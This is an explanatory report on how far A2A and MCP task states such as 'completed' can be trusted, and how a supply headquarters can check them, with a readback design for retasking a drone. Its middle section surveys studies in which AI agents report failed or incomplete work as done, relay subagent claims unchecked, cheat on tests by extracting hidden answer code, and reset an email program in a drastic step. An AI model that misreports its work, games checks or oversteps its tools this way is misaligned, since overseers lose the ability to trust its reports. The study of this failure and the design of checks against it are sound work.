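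Corti also gives "submitted" a stronger meaning than A2A does. Its documentation defines a submitted task as one that the agent has accepted but not started. Yet Corti can still move the task to "rejected", for example because of an unpaid bill. An integrator who therefore translated "submitted" as WILCO would show the duty officer a promise that the server could withdraw a moment later.

The headquarters could lose the distinctions again if it displays the contractor's tasks in Lattice, where both "rejected" and "failed" become DONE_NOT_OK. A task waiting for a login is harder to map because it has not ended, and Lattice's standard sequence has no status for a pause. The developer might leave it at EXECUTING, and the duty officer would then see a task in progress and have no reason to call anyone about the login.

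## What can the tasking side check from a reported state?

The planning agent at the supply headquarters can run three checks on the "completed" status it received at 2140. Each check needs different evidence, and a report can pass two and still be false.

| Check | What it tests | What the planning agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The message is valid, and the task may enter this state now | The message, the task's earlier states and the specification |
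| Origin | The contractor's server sent the message, and nobody altered it on the way | A certificate, key or shared secret |
| Truth | The trucking company has the booking | Evidence from outside the exchange |

Software can easily check the form and origin of every message automatically, so designers may be tempted to show a green tick when a message passes both checks. A duty officer could easily read that tick as confirmation that there is a truck.

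### Tools for checking form and origin

The A2A Inspector is a web tool that connects to an A2A agent at a given address. According to *Announcing the A2A Inspector*, it fetches the agent's card, runs "basic validation" on the card and messages, and shows the raw data behind each message. Ghumare advises developers to check the card in the Inspector before writing the code that does the agent's work. This is good advice because the first mistake is usually in the card. However, a card can pass these checks before the agent behind it can do anything.

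Ghumare's next steps test how the server behaves. The developer sends a request and checks that the server returns a task rather than a plain message, then opens a stream and checks that the first event is a task. The developer then registers a webhook and shuts down the client partway through a task to see whether updates still arrive. An integrator could run the same tests on the contractor's server.

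*ITK* (2026), a2aproject's Integration Testing Kit, tests whether different A2A software libraries and versions work together by sending one nested instruction along a chain of agents that use different transport methods. A passing test shows that a truck order can get through such a chain, but not that the last agent can find a truck.

Developers disagree about which tool is the official test of conformance. Ghumare calls the Integration Testing Kit the closest thing to a conformance suite. *a2a-compliance*, UltraSkye's documentation for a third-party checker, calls the project's Technology Compatibility Kit authoritative for people who write A2A libraries. In April 2026 that kit was testing against version 0.3.0, so an integrator whose supplier claims to have passed should ask which kit and which version. UltraSkye's checker is for people who run agents. It grades any agent at a web address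 within seconds and also probes the agent's security, including encryption.

To confirm where a reported state came from, the planning agent can check the server's certificate whenever it looks up a task. Webhook notices need a different check, because the contractor's server opens the connection to the headquarters. Ghumare recommends giving each webhook registration its own secret token and checking it on every notice. If the headquarters gave all its suppliers the same token, any of them could send a "completed" notice for another supplier's task.

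None of these tools can show whether the booking exists, because the contractor's server can send the same valid message over the same authenticated connection either way.

A tester who already knows the right answer can learn more. For example, the integrator could place a trial order for a night when the trucking company has no vehicles and see whether the agent reports "completed". This checks whether the reported state is true, but it relies on the integrator's outside knowledge and gives only indirect evidence about tonight's truck.

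### What formal proofs about tasks assume

A more rigorous way to check form is to state the rules in logic and prove that a system can't break them. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and gives them to A2A agents and MCP tools. They define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the lifecycle of a sub-task. They write these in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what must be true over time. One of them is:

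AG(state = COMPLETED → previous_state = IN PROGRESS)

"AG" means "at every moment, however events turn out", so the formula means that a sub-task can enter "completed" only from "in progress". This is a safety property, which rules out something bad. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as every sub-task ending in "completed", "error" or "canceled".

A model checker is a program that can explore every state a model can reach to check whether a given property holds. It either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. This can expose faults that ordinary tests miss, such as two agents handing the same task back and forth forever.

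Any such proof would apply to the real system only as far as the model's assumptions do:

- **Completion follows success.** In the model, a sub-task moves to "completed" when its execution succeeds, so the state is true by definition. The sample A2A server moves a task to "completed" when a function returns, whatever the function has written.
- **Someone has vetted the agents.** The host agent uses only outside agents that a validation module has approved, partly by assessing their behavior. Allegrini and colleagues assume that this module exists and works correctly.
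- **Every call gets an answer.** The model requires each A2A or MCP call to receive a response eventually. A jammed radio link can't guarantee this.

Another property lets a sub-task start only after the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. If the contractor's agent falsely reports "completed", the headquarters can assign the escort without violating this property, and all 30 properties could hold even if no truck comes.

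The properties also differ from the protocols' own rules. An A2A task can go straight to "completed" in its first reply, so a monitor that required an "in progress" state would flag legal exchanges. The list makes "error" and "canceled" permanent but not "completed", which A2A and MCP both treat as terminal. An integrator who builds a monitor from the list should add a rule that "completed" is permanent too. The rule for "canceled" would have caught the background response that one Microsoft customer saw change from "cancelled" to "completed".

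Allegrini and colleagues leave it to future work to derive models automatically from real code. Until someone does that for the contractor's software, a proof about the model is mainly useful for designing the headquarters' own host agent.

### Beliefs or public commitments?

Researchers were arguing about what an agent's message should mean long before A2A. In the 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined a language in which agents could inform each other of facts and make requests. FIPA required any agent that implemented a message type to follow that type's official meaning. The only type every agent had to implement was "not-understood", and neither A2A nor MCP has a state for that.

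FIPA defined message meanings through the sender's beliefs and intentions. To inform the headquarters that a truck is booked, the contractor's agent would have to believe that it is. The agent could still be wrong, but it could not properly send "completed" without believing that the task was complete.

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asked how anyone could test whether a program follows such a rule. Checking the form of its messages is trivial. Checking their meaning requires a way to determine what the program believes, and Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs to programs. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues later described the same obstacle in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. The obstacle remains when a language model writes "I believe the booking went through", because that statement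 also has to be verified.

Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a precise definition of knowledge. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the program's internal state would be the same. Suppose the contractor's agent has stored a confirmation from a booking system that sometimes confirms a booking and then loses it. The agent's internal state is the same whether or not the booking survived, so the agent doesn't know that the truck is booked. It would break the rule by reporting the truck as booked, even if the booking had survived.

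This definition addresses whether a reported state is true, but applying it requires the program and a model of every system the program deals with. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed how to apply model checking to this problem, using a programming language in which developers can specify the conditions for sending each message. The headquarters has neither the contractor's program nor a model of the booking system, and a large language model has far too many possible internal states to explore this way.

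Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, took the opposite approach and defined messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind. In the same way, an agent that informs another of a fact becomes committed to its being true, and the receiver is entitled to check. Singh separates three claims that come with every message, and the headquarters can test them to different degrees:

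| Claim | For "the truck is booked" | Can the headquarters test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The message is true | The trucking company has the booking | Yes, by looking it up |
| The sender is sincere | The agent believes that the booking exists | Not reliably |
| The sender has grounds | The agent received a confirmation, for example | Only if the contractor opens its records |

Commitments suit outside agents better, because the headquarters can test the most important claim without knowing anything about the agent's internals.

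### How A2A and MCP states fit the two accounts

The task states in A2A and MCP fit neither account well. Their definitions hardly refer to what an agent believes or intends. The main exception is A2A's "rejected", which reports a decision by the agent. Even then, the headquarters doesn't have to know how the agent decided, because sending "rejected" is enough to refuse the work.

Many of the protocols' rules about states concern order. Singh objects to protocols that specify only the order of messages, because the rules would work just as well if the messages had arbitrary names. If every A2A developer renamed "completed" to "purple", a purple task would still be terminal and servers would still refuse to restart it. MCP also requires a result with each completed task, but that result can be an error report.

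"Completed" could still work as a public commitment if something outside the protocol defined what the sender owes. In Singh's account, a commitment has a debtor who makes it, a creditor who receives it, and a context, such as a marketplace, with rules for both. The headquarters could create that context in its contract, for example by defining "completed" as "the trucking company holds a booking for the right load, place and time" and making the contractor liable if this is false. Singh accepts that agents may break commitments and allows further rules about what they then owe. Such rules give a contractor a reason to report carefully, but a later refund would not get the water delivered at 0600.

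The existence of a task also doesn't show that the receiver has accepted the request. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an A2A agent as creating a task when it expects the response to take some time. Singh notes that a receiver usually has to accept a request explicitly before it is committed, unless the context has already committed it. A transport unit under the headquarters' command already has a duty to carry out its orders, but a contractor's agent may not.

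### The case for leaving truth out of the protocol

Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument offers a strong defense of the protocols' decision to define "completed" without a test. They hold that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The network between them can't provide such a function on its own, so its designers shouldn't try to make it do so.

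Saltzer and colleagues give the "I did it" reply as an example, and A2A and MCP fit it by letting the performing side report its own result. The same reasoning explains why the protocols don't test that report. They carry translations, bookings and weather reports, and a test for one is useless for the others. A check built into the protocol would also slow down tasks that don't need it, a drawback Saltzer and colleagues warn about when designers put functions in a shared layer.

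Partial checks at lower levels can improve performance. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred and the sender checks only the finished file. A file of 100 packets would arrive whole about 37 percent of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never. Checking and resending individual packets makes the transfer practical, though the sender still has to check the whole file at the end. Similarly, checking the form and origin of task reports removes malformed and forged messages early, so the headquarters can spend its effort on reports that could be true.

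Saltzer and colleagues also consider a receiving computer that takes responsibility for the action as soon as it accepts the message. This would let the sender stop waiting, much as a reliable WILCO would. They conclude that this works for some applications, but the sender may still need a final answer if the receiving application can fail or refuse. A contractor looking for a truck at night could fail or refuse, so the tasking side may still need that answer.

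The end-to-end argument only identifies where a check belongs, so someone still has to build it. If the protocol's designers leave verification to the application, the contractor's developer leaves it to the customer, and the headquarters assumes that "completed" means the result has been verified, nobody checks. The M.I.T. programmers made this mistake when they relied on the network's checks of each link.

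The argument also doesn't settle which end should do the checking. In the file transfer, one application ran at both ends, and both parts had the same purpose. The headquarters and the contractor are separate organizations, and the contractor gets paid for completed work. Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, stresses trust as a criterion for deciding where to implement a function. By that criterion, the headquarters or someone it trusts should make the deciding check on the truck, because the check is meant to catch the contractor's mistakes.

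A protocol can make a reported state easier to check without verifying that it is true. For instance, it could require each "completed" state to include a signed receipt or a reference that the tasking side can look up elsewhere. The protocol's designers could require this without knowing anything about the task's subject matter.

### What no acknowledgment can establish over a bad link

Even honest agents can't always reach certainty by exchanging messages. The Two Generals problem in computer science illustrates this with two armies on opposite hills that will win only if they attack together. Their messengers have to cross a valley where the enemy may catch them.

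Suppose the escort commander and the contractor's dispatcher are coordinating over a radio link that may lose any message. The truck should leave at 0300 only if the escort goes too. The dispatcher proposes 0300 and the commander agrees. The commander can't tell whether the agreement arrived, so the dispatcher acknowledges it, but then the dispatcher can't tell whether the acknowledgment arrived.

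More messages won't fix this. Suppose some fixed exchange guaranteed that both would go or both would stay, and that it was the shortest one that worked. Its last message might get lost without the sender finding out, so the sender has to go whether or not it arrives. The receiver then has to go without it too, or the two would act differently whenever it was lost. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest, so no such exchange exists.

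The result rules out a guarantee of joint action by a deadline. One side can still learn something, because a dispatcher who receives the commander's agreement knows that the proposal got through. Success can also still be very likely. If the link loses one message in ten at random, four copies will all be lost only once in 10,000 attempts. This calculation doesn't hold under jamming, which can block all four copies together.

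A two-phase commit keeps the parties from acting differently by letting them wait for a lost decision, but that doesn't solve the problem here because the field site needs its water by 0600. Wooldridge's language avoids the problem by assuming that every message arrives and making the sender wait until it does.

The headquarters can decide in advance who should act on weaker assurance. An escort that turns up without a truck wastes some fuel and a few hours, but a truck without an escort may be lost. The escort should therefore go once it has agreed, and the truck should leave only if that agreement has reached the dispatcher. A lost message then leads to the less serious mistake, an escort without a truck. Controllers follow the same principle when they keep airspace clear for an aircraft that may never have received its clearance.

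### How much should "completed" change the planning agent's estimate?

A report can be useful without being certain, and its value depends on how the agent behaves when it fails. Let p be the chance, before any report, that the contractor's agent books the truck. Let s be the share of successful bookings that the agent reports as done, and f the share of failed bookings that it also reports as done. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the truck is booked once the agent has reported it:

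P(done | reported) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the chance that the agent books the truck and reports success. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the agent fails to book it but still reports success.

Suppose the headquarters places 1,000 orders, with p = 0.8 and s = 0.98. The agent books 800 trucks and correctly reports 784 of them as "completed". It fails on the other 200 orders, and f determines how many of those it also reports as "completed". All figures here are illustrative.

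| f | True "completed" reports | False "completed" reports | Chance that a reported truck is booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 784 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 784 | 60 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 784 | 180 | 0.81 |
| 0.98 | 784 | 196 | 0.80 |

In the last row, f equals s. The agent is as likely to report "completed" after a failure as after a success, so the report leaves the estimate at 0.80. If f were higher than s, a "completed" report would be a reason to doubt the booking.

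The value of s barely matters in this example, although it is the number a supplier's demonstration is most likely to show. An agent that reports nearly all its successes will look dependable to anyone who sees only its successes. To estimate f, the integrator has to see what the agent reports when it fails.

A high f also makes the absence of a "completed" report a less reliable sign that no truck is booked. With f = 0.9, the agent doesn't report "completed" for 36 of the 1,000 orders, but 16 of those have a truck booked. If the planning agent ordered a replacement for all 36, it would end up with two trucks 44 percent of the time. With f = 0.3, the agent doesn't report "completed" for 156 orders, and the same 16, or about 10 percent, have a truck booked.

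An integrator can estimate how often "completed" is right, without knowing s or f, by checking a random sample of completed orders against the trucking company's records. However, the estimate applies only to orders of similar difficulty. If a storm closes roads and p falls to 0.4 while f stays at 0.3, the chance that a truck reported as booked really is booked falls from 0.93 to 0.69. The headquarters would still see "completed" from the same agent, even though a mistake would do the most harm on such a night.

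### A second check and a repeated report

An independent check can provide much stronger evidence than the agent's report. Suppose the planning agent looks up each reported booking in the trucking company's system. The lookup finds 95 percent of real bookings, but it also wrongly shows a booking in 2 percent of cases where no booking exists, perhaps because a record is out of date.

The poor agent, with f = 0.9, makes 964 "completed" reports, of which 180 are false. The lookup confirms about 745 of the true reports and only about 4 of the false ones, so a truck with both a "completed" report and a successful lookup is booked about 99.5 percent of the time. If the lookup finds nothing, the chance falls to 18 percent, and the headquarters should keep the standby vehicle. Nearly all the assurance comes from the lookup, because a successful lookup would still give about 99.5 percent without the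 agent's report.

This calculation assumes that the two checks go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the agent has booked the truck for the wrong date, and the planning agent searches only for the booking reference. The search will find the booking but won't reveal the mistake. Comparing the booking's date, place and load with the original order would catch it. A second language model that reads only the first agent's summary has the same weakness, because a false statement in the summary can mislead it too.

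Relaying a report adds no evidence. Suppose the planning agent forwards "completed" to a logistics display, whose software sends it on to the escort commander's tablet. The commander now has the report from three sources, but the planning agent and the display forward every "completed" they receive, whether or not the booking exists, so f equals s for each of them.

Counting all three reports as independent can cause a large error. With p = 0.8, s = 0.98 and f = 0.3, three independent reports would raise the chance that the truck is booked to about 99.3 percent, but one report that appears three times raises it only to 93 percent. A commander who counted all three would expect about one false booking in 140 and get one in 14.

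The same mistake can happen inside the contractor's system. If its software copies "completed" from the MCP booking task into the A2A task, the headquarters could see two records that come from a single report. To count the evidence correctly, the headquarters has to trace each "completed" back to whatever first observed the booking.

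## How often do agents report work as done when it is not?

How far the planning agent can trust "completed" depends largely on what the contractor's agent reports when it fails. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured how often agents reported failed tasks as done. The share ranged from 3 percent in one set of customer-service tasks to 89 percent for an older model working with personal apps. The tasks, models and methods of checking the outcome differ so much that no single rate applies to every agent.

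### Four causes of a false report

Suppose the headquarters receives "completed" and the trucking company has no booking. There are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | How it could happen with the truck |
|---|---|
| Misstated work | The model never called the booking tool but reports that it booked a truck |
| Misread output | The tool returned "request received", and the model took this for a confirmed booking |
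| False tool report | The tool returned a confirmation, but the trucking company's system never saved the booking |
| Automatic label | The model wrote that it had found no truck, and the wrapper marked the task "completed" because an answer had come back |

The planning agent would see the same word in all four cases. Checking the trucking company's records would show that the report was false each time, but not why. Finding the cause requires the record of the agent's tool calls, and if a tool made a false report, someone may have to examine the tool itself to discover it.

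### Failed tasks that agents called successes

Tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, scores each run by comparing the final database with a reference, according to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). The score shows whether the agent did the job, but not what it told the customer.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared the two in 9,876 published runs of a successor test, tau2-bench, in which eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, handled airline, retail and telecom requests. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted the agents' closing messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". Human labels agreed with the sorting in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

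The agent reported success in 36 percent of the failed runs and reported failure or transferred the customer in 44 percent. The remaining messages were ambiguous. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13 percent of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning often consisted of arguments that an action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

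The 616 false successes are 36 percent of the failures but 6 percent of all runs. A supplier could truthfully quote either number. The headquarters needs the 36 percent figure, because it corresponds to f, the share of failed bookings that the agent reports as done.

False successes made up nearly half of the airline and retail failures, but only 3 percent of those in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. An agent may be less likely to claim it has fixed a phone when the customer can see that it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only one of the three settings with such a check and produced just 15 false successes.

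Advani also used AppWorld, in which agents operate email, payment and shopping apps and record their own status as "success" or "fail". Automated tests then check the state of the apps. Agents recorded "success" in 76 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The rate was 88 percent on the easiest tasks and 70 percent on the hardest, so routine orders don't necessarily need less checking. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

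These figures leave out two of the four agent designs in AppWorld because those designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. Excluding them makes sense for a study of how models judge their own work, but a customer using either design would see every failed task that ran to the end reported as a success.

Other models did not reliably detect false successes when they read the record. Advani had five models judge the tau2-bench runs and scored how well they told false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with a full description of what the task required. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

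### A live service with a deadline

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested seven models on a working data service with several storage sites. The agents used five MCP tools to copy a file to a named site or delete it from every site, with a deadline of 30 seconds. A separate program, which the agents could not influence, checked the sites every three seconds.

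In 56 of the copying runs, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer, so the file could not arrive in time, although the service accepted every call and appeared healthy. Anyone relying on the agent's report would have wrongly counted 37 of these runs as successful. Without the delay, the number was 21 out of 56. Some models had given a site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but copied nothing.

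The test is strict because a file five seconds late counts as a failure. Some of the agents' reports were therefore premature and would have become true if the user had waited. The field site needs its water by 0600, so whether a report was premature or simply wrong matters less to the people there.

### Work that the agent never did

Agents' false claims about their own actions drew attention in April 2025, when the research group Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and then tests newer models.

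They gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files in each job fit within every model's limit on text. The transcript of tool calls showed which files the agent had opened, and a single line found only in one file was enough for that file to count. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. Another model compared the agent's final account with the list of missed files:

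| Agent's account of an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two rows combined made up between 59 percent (Claude Opus 5) and 96 percent (GPT-5.6 Luna) of each model's incomplete reviews. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after it changed its training, claimed a complete review in 48 percent of their incomplete runs.

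Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

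They also ran 1,200 reviews in which they either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the work to other agents. Delegation generally made the reviews more complete. When a delegated review was still incomplete, however, the final account did not mention the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues cite a similar warning in Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A planning agent does the same when it passes on a contractor's "completed" without checking it.

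### Reports from real programming work

Real users' sessions give a better idea of everyday reporting, although the truth is harder to establish afterwards. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from coding agents with the session records. In 162 of them (37 percent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This figure isn't comparable with Advani's 36 percent because it is a share of all reports rather than of failed tasks, and it includes wrong counts and faulty explanations.

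Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and found that 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these agents had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A logistics agent would make the same error if it reported a delivery as dispatched on time when the truck was heading to the wrong field site.

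Reports of failure seem to be more reliable than reports of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build or improve other agents. It found nine unsupported final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records didn't contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A separate part of the test compared the resulting agents' claims with logs, system state and output files, and found a contradiction in 13 of 33 runs. If failure reports are also more reliable elsewhere, the headquarters can act on a "failed" or "rejected" with more confidence than on a "completed".

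A report can also mislead without containing anything false. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested how well a model could answer questions about the state of a task from the user's instructions and the agent's reports alone, compared with the full record of the work. Across 37 tasks, the model could recover 40.7 percentage points less without the full record. The missing facts can include failed attempts and departures from the original instructions. For example, a contractor's agent might truthfully report that it booked a truck but omit that it could find only a smaller one than requested.

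### Successful checks and tools that mislead

Some agents check their work and still reach the wrong conclusion. In one test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test entry that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned, then reported that it had fixed the fault. In the ordinary version of the task, all 17 runs ended with a real repair and a correct report. The researchers built the altered version to test their own checking program, so the result does not show how often agents make this mistake in normal use.

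Yang and colleagues found a simpler misreading. An agent ran a code checker but kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", although that line showed only that the checker had run. A later check found an error.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts and control of their own virtual computers. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a fictional password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it took the drastic step of resetting the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can occur and did not estimate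 how often.

In other cases the agent has no way of knowing that its tool has failed. MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, checks the format of a request to change a record and then tells the agent that the change succeeded, without changing anything. Its designers documented this as a simplification. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) gives it as an example of a wider problem and confirms defects that agents could encounter in four published benchmarks. This shows that false tool reports occur in test software, but not how often they occur in working systems.

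### Reports made before the end of a task

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, came closest to testing protocol states. They told agents in tau2-bench to end each message to the customer with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO, while still gathering information
- READY, when about to act but with nothing changed yet
- POST_OBS, when something has changed but work remains
- COMPLETED, when nothing remains to be done

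The first and last resemble "input required" and "completed" in A2A, and POST_OBS is a stricter form of "working". To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed each conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the system and read its state.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks hardly ever included a tag. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 did include tags, which were usually correct before the models acted and after they finished, but only 6 to 12 percent of the time in the middle of a task. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, and the rest were premature reports of completion. If the contractor's agent made the more common mistake, the headquarters might cancel an order thinking nothing had happened yet, when the agent had already booked the truck.

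Some newer models made the opposite mistake and reported finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time in the middle of a task, but when a task was complete, it said so only 48 percent of the time and otherwise named an earlier stage. A headquarters that received such a report might order a second truck. Astra also put its tags inside a data format it had not been asked to use, so a program that accepted only the requested format would have read none of them.

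In a second test, built from scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Agents then falsely reported the whole task as completed at 64.4 percent of checkpoints, up from 6.2 percent. Because the test made both changes at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise. The agents may have treated their own part as the whole task. A contractor's agent that hands a booking to another company's system could do the same.

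Wang and colleagues note that many agent frameworks let signals from the model help decide whether to continue or stop. In one of their examples, a customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but declared the task done, and the software stopped.

### Who decides what counts as success

All these rates depend on the definition of success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much that definition can affect results. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50 percent time horizon is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

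The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gives 71 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

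A check of the end state can have the same weakness, because an agent may reach the right result in a way the order forbids. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites a 2026 study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of reported successes. For example, the contractor's agent might book a real truck from a company the headquarters has barred for security reasons. A search would find the booking, and the headquarters would have to decide whether the task was complete.

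### Which causes each study can identify

| Study | Evidence used to establish the truth | Causes it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | Final state of the database or apps | Automatic labels in AppWorld. It counts other false reports without separating their causes |
| Orzechowski and colleagues | Storage sites, checked by a separate program, and the agent's calls | It separates an agent's wrong or missing call from a slow service, but not misstated work from misread output |
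| Smyth and colleagues | Transcript of tool calls | Misstated work |
| Yang and colleagues | Full session records | Misstated work and misread output |
| *AgentSWE* | Run records, logs, system state and output files | Misstated work, including claims about code that never ran, and claims that contradict results the agent had seen |
| *Incident-Arena* | Outcome checks and the tool output the agent saw | Misread output |
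| *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* | The tools' behavior and the records they should change | False tool reports |
| Wang and colleagues | Replayed system state | Missing and wrong reports, but not why the model made them |

Transcripts and session records contain what a tool returned, whether or not it was true. If a booking tool returned a false confirmation, a reviewer who read only the transcript would conclude that the agent had reported accurately.

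### What the studies leave untested

None of these studies compares an A2A or MCP task state with what actually happened. Orzechowski and colleagues used MCP tools but took the claim of completion from the agent's own report. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a test with five applications whose agents delegate work over A2A and call tools through MCP. It aims to detect and locate faults from data the software records while running, not to measure how often a "completed" state is false.

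The published rates could therefore be too high for an agent whose wrapper tests the result before sending "completed", and too low for one whose wrapper sends "completed" after any answer.

None of the studies used a military workflow either, though armed forces may have run unpublished tests. Most of the evidence comes from customer service, programming and office software, where the result is a database entry or a file that someone can inspect. A physical task such as delivering water leaves less evidence in a computer. Two studies of simulated robots come a little closer. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) sets out rules for comparing a robot agent's final report with the hidden state of the simulator, and counts an honest report of failure as correct. In *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed a task also sometimes mistook failure for success, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in every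 trial. Claude did not fail any trials, so the experiment can't show what it would have reported after a failure.

Military conditions could raise or lower the rates. A broken radio link might leave an agent with an old reading, like the test entry that succeeded just before the database fault returned. But the unit at the field site can see whether a truck has arrived, and the only tau2-bench setting in which the customer could check the result had by far the lowest rate of false success.

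## What can integrators add so that a state comes with evidence?

The supply headquarters wants to know whether Mill Bridge survived last night's flood before it sends trucks across. A surveillance drone is watching a road junction nearby, and an agent at the drone unit can change the drone's route. At 12:40 the planning agent sends the drone agent an order over A2A: "Re-task the drone to photograph Mill Bridge before 14:00."

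With nothing added to the protocol, the exchange might look like this:

| Time | What the planning agent sends or receives | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| 12:40 | Sends the order | Nothing yet |
| 12:40 | Receives "submitted" and a task identifier | The drone unit's server has recorded a task |
| 12:41 | Receives "working" | Nothing more |
| 13:38 | Receives "completed" and a file named mill_bridge.jpg | It has an image file |

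A photograph gives the headquarters more to examine than a booking reference does, but it could show Old Mill Bridge, which crosses the same river four kilometers downstream, or be an archive picture from before the flood. The planning agent would receive the same states in either case, and so far it can check only that the order was received.

### A readback before the drone moves

The headquarters can agree with the drone unit that the unit's agent will pause before changing the drone's route. The agent moves the task to "input required" and sends back its reading of the order, which the planning agent confirms or corrects. Unless the planning agent has asked for an immediate reply, this readback will be the first reply it gets.

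The agent should restate the order in the form it will use to fly, not copy it word for word:

| Item | In the order | In the readback | What the planning agent compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mill Bridge | Coordinates, and the road the bridge carries | The headquarters' own coordinates and map |
| Time | Before 14:00 local time | Before 12:00 UTC | Whether both are the same moment |
| Limits | Stay above 300 meters and west of the river road | 300 meters above the ground, and the boundary as a line of coordinates | The units, the reference height and the line |

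Ordinary code can compare the readback with the order. If the agent has chosen Old Mill Bridge, the coordinates it reads back will be four kilometers off, and the planning agent will find the mistake while the drone is still over the junction. If the agent has read 14:00 as UTC, the deadline it reads back will be two hours late. After a correction, the agent should read back the whole order again, because it might fix the place but drop a limit.

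A readback lets the headquarters check "understood". It can also support "accepted" if the agent adds its planned arrival time and, once it has confirmation, replies with an agreed phrase such as "will comply". The headquarters can test part of that promise by checking whether the drone has enough battery for the trip.

The comparison misses any mistake that both sides share. If both take their coordinates from a database that has swapped the two bridges' names, they will agree on the wrong bridge. The planning agent can also check the road, provided that detail comes from another source.

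A2A also doesn't stop the drone agent from changing the route while it waits for an answer. The drone unit could prevent this by having the software in front of the autopilot refuse a new route until it receives a confirmation code directly from the headquarters.

The exchange takes seconds over a good link and perhaps several minutes over a bad one, so the two sides should agree on a deadline, such as 12:50. If the agent has no confirmation by then, it leaves the drone at the junction, and the planning agent alerts the duty officer.

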